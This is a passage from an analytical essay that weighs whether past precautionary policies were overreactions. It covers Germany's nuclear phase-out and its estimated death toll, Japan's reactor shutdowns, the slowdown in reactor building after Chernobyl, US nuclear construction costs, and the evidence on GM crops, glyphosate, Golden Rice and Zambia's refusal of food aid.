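Around 2000, a German government of Social Democrats and Greens decided to close every reactor by 2022. Ten years later, Angela Merkel's government pushed the last closure back into the 2030s. On 15 March 2011, four days after the tsunami, her government shut eight of the country's seventeen reactors. About 250,000 people joined protests over the following weeks, and by the end of May the government had returned to the 2022 deadline. The eight reactors never reopened, and the last three of the other nine closed in April 2023.

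Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the effects of the closures up to 2017, by which time ten reactors had closed. Coal became cheaper over the same period and wind and solar power grew fast, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. They therefore trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017, which covered each large plant's output, electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and which other plants were available. They then ran the model twice for the whole period studied, once with conditions as they were and once with the closed reactors back at 80% of their capacity. The difference between the two runs is their estimate of the closures' effects. On data held back from training, the model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output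 and 93% of the variation in their annual output.

The closures removed about 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal plants supplied 28.5 TWh of the replacement, extra net imports 10.2 TWh and gas plants 8.3 TWh. Lignite (brown coal) made up most of the rest. Wholesale prices rose by 3.9%, and the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions rose by 13%.

To estimate deaths, Jarvis and colleagues took published figures for the harm done by about 400 large European coal plants and applied them to the extra pollution. This gave about 1,100 more deaths a year, which they valued at $8.7 billion. They then added the climate damage, the extra fuel and some illness, and subtracted $0.2 billion for the accidents and waste avoided, for a total of about $12 billion a year. They also used a second method, based on readings from air-quality monitors and counting only people within 20 kilometres of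 a plant. That gave $4.3 billion for the deaths, which implies about 540 a year. In the version later published in a journal, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) put the total cost at €3 to €8 billion a year. The whole range is below the $12 billion that people still quote.

In their working paper, Jarvis and colleagues test whether the closures could have been worth the money. They assume that Germany would otherwise have run reactors until 2032, which brings the cost to roughly $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident is about $750 billion, so the closures would have paid for themselves only if the reactors had a one-in-three chance of causing an accident on that scale within the 21 years. A statistical study they cite gives a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years, and Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors.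 If its reactors were of average safety, the chance of an accident there over the 21 years was about 1% at most. Using €3 billion a year instead of $12 billion lowers the break-even chance to about one in ten, still far above that 1%. By this reckoning the phase-out was an overreaction in the strict sense.

In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, the energy researcher Mark Delucchi objects that everyone already knew coal was probably worse for society than nuclear power. He thinks it matters more how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. The study does not settle that question. The extra deaths came from coal smoke, and Germany could have avoided most of them by closing coal plants first and reactors later. It also could not count on renewables to remove the problem quickly. *Out of phase*, emLab's summary of the published study, reports that the effects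 lasted through 2019 even after allowing for the extra wind and solar power that the phase-out encouraged.

Other estimates for Germany vary widely. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total. WePlanet (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear power, claims 24,000. At 1,100 deaths a year, the total for the twelve years to 2023 would be about 13,000. WePlanet's figure is higher partly because it assumes that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity, whereas in the study by Jarvis and colleagues coal and lignite replaced about two-thirds. WePlanet's figure for carbon dioxide, 950 million tonnes for 800 TWh, works out at 1.2 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a rate that only lignite plants reach.

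### Japan's electricity bills

Japan's power companies also shut their reactors after the accident, and by September 2013 none was running. Jarvis and colleagues note that part of the harm there came through electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied this effect in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, because they had to import more fuel. The economists compared cities across these regions and found that where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which hold 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600, twice the number of deaths that officials have linked to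 the evacuation.

Imported gas was unusually expensive in those years, so the same shutdown at another time might have killed fewer people. Japan also had better reasons than Germany for closing its reactors at first. It lies in an earthquake zone, its regulator had just failed badly, and inspectors needed time to check whether other plants had the same weaknesses. Those reasons support a pause for inspection more than leaving most of the reactors idle for years.

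### The reactors missing after Chernobyl

The largest estimate comes from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a paper marked as preliminary. It attributes a loss of 318 million years of life to the slowdown in building reactors after Chernobyl. The three economists began with the 34 countries that have had nuclear power and measured how fast the number of working reactors grew each year. After 1986, growth was lower by an average of 0.301 reactors per country per year. Over the next 38 years, that gives

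0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years = 389 missing reactors.

Next they used satellite measurements of haze from the years after 2000. Haze over the nearest city fell by about a fifth after a nuclear plant opened. They converted this drop into a reduction in fine-particle pollution, then into a gain in life expectancy, and calculated that one more plant would save 816,058 years of life. Multiplying this by 389 gives about 317 million years, which the paper rounds to 318 million.

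The calculation multiplies 389 reactors by the life-years per plant, but a typical plant has two or more reactors. At two reactors per plant, the total falls by half. The conversion to life expectancy also assumes that people breathe the cleaner air all their lives, but by 2024 the average missing reactor would have run for only about nineteen years.

The paper's figure per plant looks high in any case. At the European rate for coal given earlier, 24.6 deaths per TWh, a plant with two large reactors that replaced coal for forty years would prevent about 15,000 deaths. If each death takes away ten years of life, a common assumption, that is 150,000 life-years, less than a fifth of the paper's figure. Coal does more harm in crowded countries with dirtier coal plants, but most of the missing reactors would have been in rich democracies.

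The calculation depends most on the assumption that without Chernobyl, countries would have kept adding reactors at the earlier pace. It attributes the whole difference between growth before and after 1986 to the accident. But oil prices also collapsed that year, and some countries had less need for new reactors. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power by 1990 and had little use for many more reactors, yet its slowdown counts towards the 389. For Britain, the paper extends the earlier trend and finds 40 missing reactors. If they were of modern size, they would generate about 300 TWh a year, roughly all the electricity that Britain uses.

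A different method could also have made the estimate larger. When Makarin and colleagues adjusted for national income or for each country's own trend, the fall in growth was about twice as big. They warn that the estimate "should not be interpreted literally". They offer it to show that more reactors would have meant much cleaner air, a more modest conclusion that is well supported.

They also found that democracies that stopped building reactors kept their old ones running for longer. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to those in other countries, and the predicted risk of incidents rose by about a quarter of its usual level. Most of these incidents are less serious than meltdowns. Still, people who opposed new reactors because they feared accidents may have left their countries relying on more dangerous ones.

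### When American utilities stopped ordering

An electricity company starts building a reactor a few years after ordering it and may not connect it to the grid until ten years or more after the order, so the number of working reactors reflects decisions made long before. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post about the Chernobyl paper, claims that the disaster ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. The number of working American reactors levelled off in the years after 1986, but companies had largely stopped ordering new ones more than a decade earlier.

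American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only 4 in 1975. They ordered two in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and then none for three decades. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Meanwhile they kept finishing older projects, and more than twenty reactors started up between the Chernobyl accident and 1996.

The collapse in orders had mostly financial causes. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years, and officials had talked of 1,000 reactors by 2000. After the oil embargo of 1973, growth stopped for a year and then resumed much more slowly, so utilities had ordered more plants of every kind than they needed. They cancelled or postponed coal plants as well, which fear of radiation cannot explain. Inflation raised the cost of labour and materials, while state regulators were slow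 to let utilities charge more. In 1974 Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York, skipped its dividend, which frightened investors across the industry.

High interest rates hurt nuclear power more than its rivals, because a reactor is expensive to build and earns nothing until it opens. A dollar borrowed five years before a reactor opens grows into a debt of $1.28 at 5% interest and $1.76 at 12%. Any delay adds interest, whether the cause is a lawsuit, a new safety rule or a badly run building site.

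Opponents and regulators had some influence even in this period. A court ruled in 1971 that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine the environmental effects of new plants properly, and the commission's rules multiplied over the next few years. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and demanded changes to plants that were already half built. The pause and the changes made unfinished reactors more expensive and led utilities to abandon more of them, but they cannot have caused the earlier collapse in orders.

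In a few places, opponents clearly stopped nuclear power. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that people could not safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant cost more than $5 billion and never went into commercial operation. Austrians voted in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, against opening the completed reactor at Zwentendorf. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990.

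The best evidence that Chernobyl itself changed votes comes from Sweden, where fallout varied between municipalities. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, found that people in places with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Greens, even after he adjusted for earlier opinions about nuclear power. Opposition to nuclear power grew most among people who followed local news closely.

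### Why reactors became so expensive

Public fear could have ended the nuclear industry without any law against nuclear power, if it led to safety rules that made reactors unaffordable. Makarin and colleagues cite several writers who hold a version of this view. Regulators often changed the requirements while a plant was under construction, so builders had to tear out work and do it again.

A comparison of American states provides some evidence that opposition mattered. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This roughly fits the idea that local opponents delayed reactors and left coal alone, as many environmentalists of the period did. But it is only a correlation, and the study calls the evidence suggestive.

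Comparing countries gives a less clear answer. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) compares "overnight" construction costs, which leave out interest, for reactors in seven countries. American costs rose several times over between the reactors begun in the late 1960s and those completed after Three Mile Island. French costs rose much less steeply, and South Korean costs fell.

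So reactors do not inevitably become more expensive. But France and South Korea differed from the United States in more than their regulations. In each country, one state-controlled company repeatedly built the same few designs, while dozens of American utilities ordered plants that differed from one another. The French and South Korean governments also gave opponents fewer chances to intervene, and the comparison cannot show how much each of these differences affected costs. Critics replied to Lovering and her colleagues that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay. In 2012, investigators also discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for South Korean reactor parts, which makes the country's low costs less impressive.

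In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from things other than reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of a containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of the increase. Some of the supervision was a result of stricter rules, so regulation may have mattered more than this breakdown suggests, but poor management and falling productivity on building sites also raised costs.

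Regulation costs much less once a plant is running. Makarin and colleagues report an estimate by the American Action Forum, a conservative research group, that rules, fees and liabilities cost an average nuclear plant about $60 million a year. The United States' roughly 60 plants generate about 800 TWh a year in total, so this comes to less than half a cent per kilowatt-hour.

Recent American projects went badly even with political support. In 2017 two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of half-built reactors after long delays and overspending. Two reactors of the same design in Georgia were first estimated to cost $14 billion, but that rose to $23 billion and then to about $35 billion by the time the second one opened in 2024. The federal government had guaranteed loans for the Georgia project. It was delayed because the builders had started before finishing the detailed design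 and few American firms or workers had recent experience of building a reactor, not because of protest.

### Coal, oil and the politics of fear

Fossil-fuel companies had good reason to welcome public fear of nuclear power, their competitor. Makarin and colleagues looked for the companies' influence in votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014. They compared how each politician voted when the companies had given them more money and when they had given less. Bigger donations went with more votes against nuclear power only after Chernobyl, and the change was greatest on close votes and on bills that directly affected the building of reactors. Fossil-fuel companies also increased their donations by about 40% relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle, although that estimate is imprecise.

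Similarly, a newspaper that had carried twice as much fossil-fuel advertising as another before the accident published about 20% more articles critical of nuclear power afterwards. Fossil-fuel companies had not bought extra advertising, so the economists suspect that publishers were protecting income they already had.

In Britain, miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these members each gave about one more anti-nuclear speech every eight months than expected. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, and the miners' members did not start talking more about hospitals or clean water, so a new interest in public health probably doesn't explain the change. They may simply have been speaking for voters whose pits were closing, a year after the miners lost a long strike. The government still approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, in 1987.

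This is good evidence that other industries took advantage of the fear, but it does not show that they created it or ended nuclear construction. Politicians who had already turned against nuclear power may have attracted more donations. In the United States, orders for new reactors stopped eight years before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, so donations after the accident could only have made a revival harder.

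*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier summary of the Chernobyl research, adds that construction slowed more in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuel. Qian takes this as a sign of lobbying, but a country with plenty of its own coal or gas also has less need of reactors. Japan, a democracy with very little of either, added about twenty reactors in the 25 years after Chernobyl.

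### The return to nuclear power

Public opinion has changed direction more than once. Makarin and colleagues report that the share of Americans who favoured nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016. They attribute this to Fukushima, but the same polling firm, Gallup, found 57% in favour both just before the accident and a year after it. Most of the fall came later, when oil and gas were cheap, and by 2025 support was back at 61%. In Germany, 81% backed the phase-out in a 2015 survey, but when the last reactors closed in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found 59% against the closure.

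Governments have changed their policies too. Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal its 2003 phase-out law. That month, according to SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*, President Trump signed four orders to expand the industry and called for 300 gigawatts of new plants by 2050, about three times what the country has now. American companies have also begun reopening closed reactors. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas, and in 2024 its owner agreed to restart it to supply Microsoft's data centres.

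The reversals are evidence that the fear was less durable than it seemed when governments passed laws based on it, but they are poor evidence that it was mistaken, because new findings about radiation or accidents had little to do with them. Isachenkov (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, connects the renewed interest with the Iran war, and Weibezahn (2026) adds Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the urgency of cutting carbon emissions. Data centres have also increased demand for electricity. People who still think reactors are dangerous may accept them when the alternatives look worse.

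Support could also fall again. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that after Chernobyl and Fukushima, people associated nuclear accidents with corruption and secrecy, and that builders of new plants need lasting public confidence. Lovering, who led the study of construction costs and favours nuclear power, worries about that confidence in the United States. She notes in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause soon after signing his orders. She also cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica that an official working to rewrite the rules told colleagues to assume the commission would do whatever they told it.

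## Genetically modified crops: claims, tests and the cost of restriction

Farmers have grown GM crops on a large scale since 1996 and now plant them on about 200 million hectares, mostly in North and South America. Most European governments stopped farmers from growing them, so researchers have been able to compare results with and without them.

### How a GM crop is made

To make a GM crop, biologists insert a gene into plant cells. They often use *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that naturally transfers some of its DNA into plants. They replace part of that DNA with the gene they want, let the bacterium infect the cells, and grow whole plants from the cells that took up the gene. Philippine researchers used this method on rice embryos to make rice with extra iron and zinc, as Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports.

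Nearly all GM crops grown worldwide are insect-resistant, herbicide-tolerant or both. Insect-resistant crops carry genes from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a bacterium whose proteins kill certain caterpillars and beetles by making holes in their gut lining. Mammals lack the receptors that these proteins bind to. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, most often glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup. Glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need to grow, and most glyphosate-tolerant crops have a bacterial version of the enzyme that still works. A farmer can therefore spray the whole field and kill only the weeds.

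### What opponents claimed

Opponents of GM crops have made several claims:

- GM food could poison people or give them allergies. After a court ruling in April 2024, a Greenpeace campaigner said that nobody had ever proved GM crops safe, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*.
- The crops, or the way farmers manage them, would harm butterflies and other wildlife.
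- The inserted genes would spread through pollen and seed to wild plants and to other people's fields.
- Weeds and insects would evolve resistance, and farmers would turn to harsher chemicals.
- A few companies would control the world's seed. MASIPAG, a Philippine network of farmers, scientists and campaign groups, told Davao Today that corporate seeds would displace traditional ones and trap small farmers in debt.

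These claims need different kinds of evidence. A feeding trial can test whether maize is toxic, but it has no bearing on who should own the seed.

### Pusztai's potatoes, the monarch and Séralini's rats

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and damaged their immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that deters insects. His institute suspended him and did not renew his contract. In 1999 a Royal Society panel judged the work flawed in design, execution and analysis.

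Pusztai and a colleague, Stanley Ewen, published part of it in the *Lancet* that October. Groups of six rats ate one of three diets for ten days: GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin added. The gut lining thickened in some of the rats that ate GM potatoes, and in one part of the intestine the lectin alone did not seem to explain the thickening. Pusztai suspected that the process of genetic modification itself was the cause. Critics replied that the GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in starch and other nutrients, and that raw potato is bad for rats anyway. Nobody has independently reproduced the result, and the potatoes never went on sale.

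The alarm about monarch butterflies came from a better experiment. In 1999 John Losey and colleagues at Cornell University dusted pollen from Bt maize onto leaves of milkweed, the only plant that monarch caterpillars eat. After four days, 56% of the caterpillars on those leaves were alive, compared with all of those on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen. Each group had only about 25 caterpillars, but the effect was real. It was also unsurprising, because Bt maize produces a toxin that kills caterpillars.

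Losey had not measured how much pollen lands on milkweed in and around maize fields. Several teams did, and in 2001 they reported that caterpillars seldom ate a harmful dose, because maize sheds pollen for only a week or two and most of it falls close to the plants. One type of Bt maize, grown on less than 2% of American maize land, did have pollen toxic enough to harm them in the field, and its makers withdrew it.

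Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French molecular biologist, announced the most frightening result in September 2012, with photographs of rats with huge tumours. His team kept 200 rats for two years in groups of ten males and ten females. Some ate a glyphosate-tolerant maize called NK603, some drank water containing Roundup, some had both, and a control group had neither. The paper reported more tumours and earlier deaths among the treated rats.

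Ten rats per group are too few for a cancer study of this length, for which the usual standard is fifty of each sex. Séralini also used a strain in which tumours are common in old age. In the worst comparison he described, seven of ten treated females died early, compared with two of ten controls. If the diets made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, and he compared nine treated groups of each sex with the controls. Higher doses also did not consistently do more harm than lower ones.

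The journal retracted the paper in 2013, saying that the results were inconclusive and that it had found no fraud. Another journal republished it the next year. Kenya's government had banned imports of GM food two months after the paper first appeared, partly because of it, and did not lift the ban until 2022.

### Evidence from people and animals that ate GM crops

A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications in 2016. It found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared health trends in the United States and Canada, where people had been eating GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people ate very little of it. The trends for cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism and food allergies showed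 no divergence that GM food would explain.

Such a crude comparison would miss a small effect, as studies of low radiation doses would. But the case for harm from low doses relies on the cancers that larger doses cause. Nobody has shown that any amount of an approved GM crop causes disease, so there is no larger effect to extrapolate from.

Newer evidence supports the committee's conclusion. After the Séralini affair, the European Union paid for a two-year trial of the same maize, with fifty rats of each sex in each group. Pablo Steinberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that they found no harm. In 2014 Alison Van Eenennaam and Amy Young of the University of California, Davis, examined American records of more than 100 billion farm animals, mostly chickens, from before and after GM feed became common, and found no decline in their health. But most farm animals die young, so these records are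 weak evidence about diseases that develop slowly.

The fear of allergies had a sounder basis. In the 1990s a seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to improve them as animal feed. Tests on blood from people with nut allergies showed that the beans would probably make them ill, and the company abandoned the product. In 2000 campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a Bt maize that American regulators had approved only for animals because they could not rule out allergies. Several dozen people reported reactions. Government scientists tested blood from 17 of them and found no evidence that the maize had caused their reactions.

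The fear that approved GM foods were poisoning people was a false alarm. Testing each new crop before sale was not an overreaction, because a new crop could be harmful and testing caught one that was. The European refusals that relied on health fears look more like regulators mistaking safe crops for harmful ones.

### Weeds, insects and stray genes

Critics were right that weeds would become resistant to glyphosate, which Monsanto scientists had argued in 1997 was unlikely. Suppose one weed in a field of a million survives glyphosate, and each survivor leaves a hundred descendants the next year. If the farmer uses only glyphosate, the field will have a hundred resistant weeds after one year, ten thousand after two and a million after three. Resistance has taken longer to spread in real fields, but more than fifty species now have populations that resist glyphosate.

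Seed companies responded with crops that also tolerated older weedkillers, such as dicamba, which can drift onto neighbouring land. Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, estimated that dicamba damaged about 3.6 million acres of American soybeans in 2017. Federal courts have twice struck down approvals for spraying it over growing crops. Glyphosate resistance also appears where nobody grows GM crops. The cause is heavy reliance on one weedkiller, which GM crops made convenient.

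Insects have also evolved resistance to Bt crops, at rates that depended on what farmers did. American regulators required growers to plant some non-Bt crops as refuges, where susceptible insects could survive and breed with resistant ones. The United States had eliminated the pink bollworm from its cotton fields by 2018, partly by planting Bt cotton and partly by releasing sterile moths. In India, farmers mostly skipped the refuges, and the pink bollworm became a serious pest again.

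The evidence on wildlife is mixed. In trials funded by the British government, researchers split more than sixty fields each of beet, spring oilseed rape and maize in half and sowed one side with a herbicide-tolerant GM variety. The crops affected wildlife through the weedkillers sprayed on them. The 2003 results showed fewer weeds, and fewer bees or butterflies, on the GM side for beet and spring oilseed rape. For maize, the GM side had more weeds and more of some insects, because farmers had treated the conventional maize with a particularly harsh weedkiller.

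This may have happened to the monarch as well. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that milkweed in the American Midwest had fallen by 58% since 1999, mainly because glyphosate killed it in fields of tolerant crops. Other researchers attributed more of the butterfly's decline to bad weather and deaths during migration. The Bt pollen that made people fear for the monarch did little harm, but if the milkweed explanation is correct, they were right that genetically modified crops endangered it.

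Genes have spread as well, and the damage has been mostly commercial. In 2006 traces of an unapproved GM rice turned up in the American harvest. Foreign buyers stopped buying, prices fell, and Bayer, which owned the rice, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million.

Ownership of seed did become concentrated, and four companies now sell more than half of the world's commercial seed. Mergers and the older trade in hybrid seed, which farmers also have to buy every year, contributed to this. Public institutes developed some GM crops, including the two that Philippine campaigners have fought hardest, Golden Rice and Bt eggplant.

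### Glyphosate

Whether glyphosate causes cancer is a separate question from whether GM crops are safe. European farmers use it widely without growing GM crops, and Bt crops do not need it. Campaigners often treat the two questions together. In August 2026, the Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* gave the use of glyphosate on GM crops as one reason shoppers want such food labelled.

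In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people receive. European and American regulators, who assess the risk at those doses, have concluded that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer in normal use.

The best evidence on whether glyphosate causes cancer comes from people who spray pesticides. A 2018 study of about 54,000 sprayers, mostly farmers in Iowa and North Carolina, found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. A 2019 analysis that combined this study with five others found that the most heavily exposed people had a 41% higher risk. About 2% of Americans develop the disease, so the risk for heavy users would rise to a little under 3%. People receive far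 smaller doses from residues in food.

Whether glyphosate causes cancer was still an open question in 2026, and some of the distrust was deserved. In late 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that found glyphosate safe, because Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without credit. In January 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to decide whether federal law bars claims that Monsanto should have put a cancer warning on the label. The next month Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, proposed to pay up to $7.25 billion to settle present and future claims. Neither a settlement nor a ruling about labels can show whether glyphosate causes cancer. The EU has approved the chemical until the end of 2033.

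### How Europe turned against GM crops

Before 1996 most Europeans had given GM food little thought. That March, British ministers who had spent years insisting that beef was safe admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. GM soybeans began to arrive from America the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither mad cow disease nor cloning had anything to do with GM crops, but opposition grew quickly. Between 1996 and 1999 it rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

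Governments and shops followed. In 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and by the spring of 1999 its main competitors had decided to do the same. Campaigners won news coverage with small stunts and had allies among the Green parties then in several governments, so they did not need mass demonstrations. People who want to pause AI development have studied this campaign.

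The EU's procedures let a minority of countries block approvals of new GM crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would do so until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, which people called a de facto moratorium because there was no formal ban. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals without justification.

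Whether Europeans were unreasonable depends on the year. Waiting for better evidence was defensible in 1999, when farmers had been growing these crops widely for only three years and officials had just been disastrously wrong about the safety of beef. By 2010 the European Commission had summarised more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventional ones. Five years later the EU let its members ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half of them did. In 2018 American farmers grew GM crops on about 75 million hectares, compared with roughly 0.1 million in the EU.

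### What farmers lost

The usual evidence for what farmers lose without GM crops comes from Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, agricultural economists who in 2014 combined 147 studies comparing GM crops with conventional ones. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, reduced pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. The gains were larger in poor countries. Nearly all the reduction in pesticides came from insect-resistant crops, which also raised yields much more than herbicide-tolerant ones did.

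The strongest objection to these figures is that farmers who choose GM seed may already be richer or more skilled, and so would get higher yields with any seed. Most of the studies could not fully separate this effect from that of the seed itself. The National Academies committee also found that average American yields had not risen faster since GM crops arrived. In India, insecticide spraying fell after Bt cotton arrived but later climbed back.

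A randomised trial avoids the bias that arises when more skilled farmers are the ones who choose modified crops. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues gave about 1,200 farmers in Bangladesh either Bt eggplant or an ordinary variety, assigning villages by lottery. Yields were about 50% higher in the Bt villages, and farmers there used over a third less pesticide. This is strong evidence for one crop with one very destructive pest, but the results would not hold for every crop in every country.

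Filipino farmers' choices are further evidence that GM maize helps those who grow it. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) cites a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimate that they grew 741,000 hectares of it in 2025, up from under 11,000 two decades earlier. According to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), surveys in four provinces found productivity 30% higher on farms that adopted Bt maize, although the seed cost about twice as much. ISAAA promotes biotechnology, so its summary deserves some caution, but farmers would be unlikely to keep paying double for seed that did not help them.

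European farmers lost less, since many of them do not have the pests that Bt crops control. Julian Park and colleagues at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that the restrictions cost EU farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year. The EU had more than ten million farms, so the average loss was less than €100 per farm a year. A 2022 analysis that Qaim helped to write estimated that growing GM crops in Europe would reduce emissions by about 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, mainly because higher yields there would mean clearing less land elsewhere. That figure depends on GM crops raising yields in Europe as they have on other continents.

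As a way to protect consumers' health, the restrictions were an overreaction in the strict sense, at least once the evidence had accumulated. No one has found an illness that they prevented, and they did some harm. They may also have spared Europe some resistant weeds, and many Europeans were willing to pay for food they preferred. But this doesn't help people in poorer countries who had more to gain from the crops.

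### Golden Rice and the lives lost to delay

Ordinary rice grains contain no beta-carotene, the yellow pigment that the body turns into vitamin A. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, working in Switzerland and Germany, announced that they had added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene. Vitamin A deficiency blinds children and weakens their resistance to infection. TRT World quotes a World Health Organization figure of up to 500,000 children blinded a year, half of whom die within twelve months.

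Advocates of Golden Rice accuse its opponents of causing many such deaths, and some speak of millions. When a Philippine court stopped the crop in 2024, AgWeb's *Golden Rice is a Golden Opportunity Worth Fighting For* called the ruling "the equivalent of a death sentence for thousands of kids". In the best-known estimate, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million life-years in India over the previous decade. If a child's death counts as thirty to sixty life-years, depending on whether one gives less weight to future years, that is equivalent to 23,000 to 47,000 deaths.

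The estimate assumes that India could have adopted Golden Rice in 2002. The rice available then contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. A child who ate 100 grams a day would get 160 micrograms. The body needs about 3.8 micrograms of beta-carotene from Golden Rice to make one of vitamin A, according to a small study of adults, so the child would get

160 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 42 micrograms of vitamin A,

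or about 15% of what a child of four to eight needs each day. Storage and cooking would reduce it further.

Researchers produced a much richer version in 2005, but one of their leading lines yielded poorly in field trials, and they had to switch to another. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these breeding problems, more than activists, were the reason farmers still did not have the rice. Supporters reply that strict rules made every step slower and more expensive, and that activists destroyed a test plot in the Philippines in 2013. Both explanations are partly true, so opponents caused only part of the delay.

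The rice may also prevent fewer deaths than advocates suggest. Gretchen Stevens and colleagues estimated that vitamin A deficiency caused about 106,000 child deaths in 2013, nearly all in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Many African children eat little rice. A trial that gave vitamin A capsules to a million Indian children found a death rate only 4% lower than among those who got none, a difference that could have been due to chance. Earlier, smaller trials had found a much larger benefit.

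Even so, the case for letting farmers try the rice is strong. Nobody has found it harmful, and the developers promised it to poor farmers without a licence fee. If it saved only a few hundred children a year, the expected benefit of allowing it would exceed any harm opponents have demonstrated. Their campaign can fairly be called an overreaction, but the largest death tolls that advocates attribute to it are exaggerated.

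### Zambia refuses food aid

In 2002 drought and poor harvests left nearly three million Zambians short of food. The United States offered maize, some of it GM, and President Levy Mwanawasa refused it, calling it poison. He sent a group of Zambian scientists abroad to study GM crops. They advised caution, and in October he confirmed the refusal.

Zambian officials had reasons for refusing GM maize besides a belief that it was poisonous. Americans had eaten it for six years without apparent harm, but mostly as a small part of a varied diet, while many Zambians ate little besides maize. If farmers planted the grain, Zambia might also lose sales to Europe, where the moratorium was in force. Neighbouring countries prevented planting by accepting GM maize only after it had been milled into flour, but Zambia refused the flour too.

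The World Food Programme found other food, the next harvest was good, and nobody has established how many people died because of the refusal, if any did. But as with the cracked dam, a decision has to be judged by what people knew when they made it. Mwanawasa risked a famine to avoid a danger for which he had almost no evidence, so his decision was an overreaction even if luck and other donors prevented the famine.

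### Europe's new law on gene-edited plants

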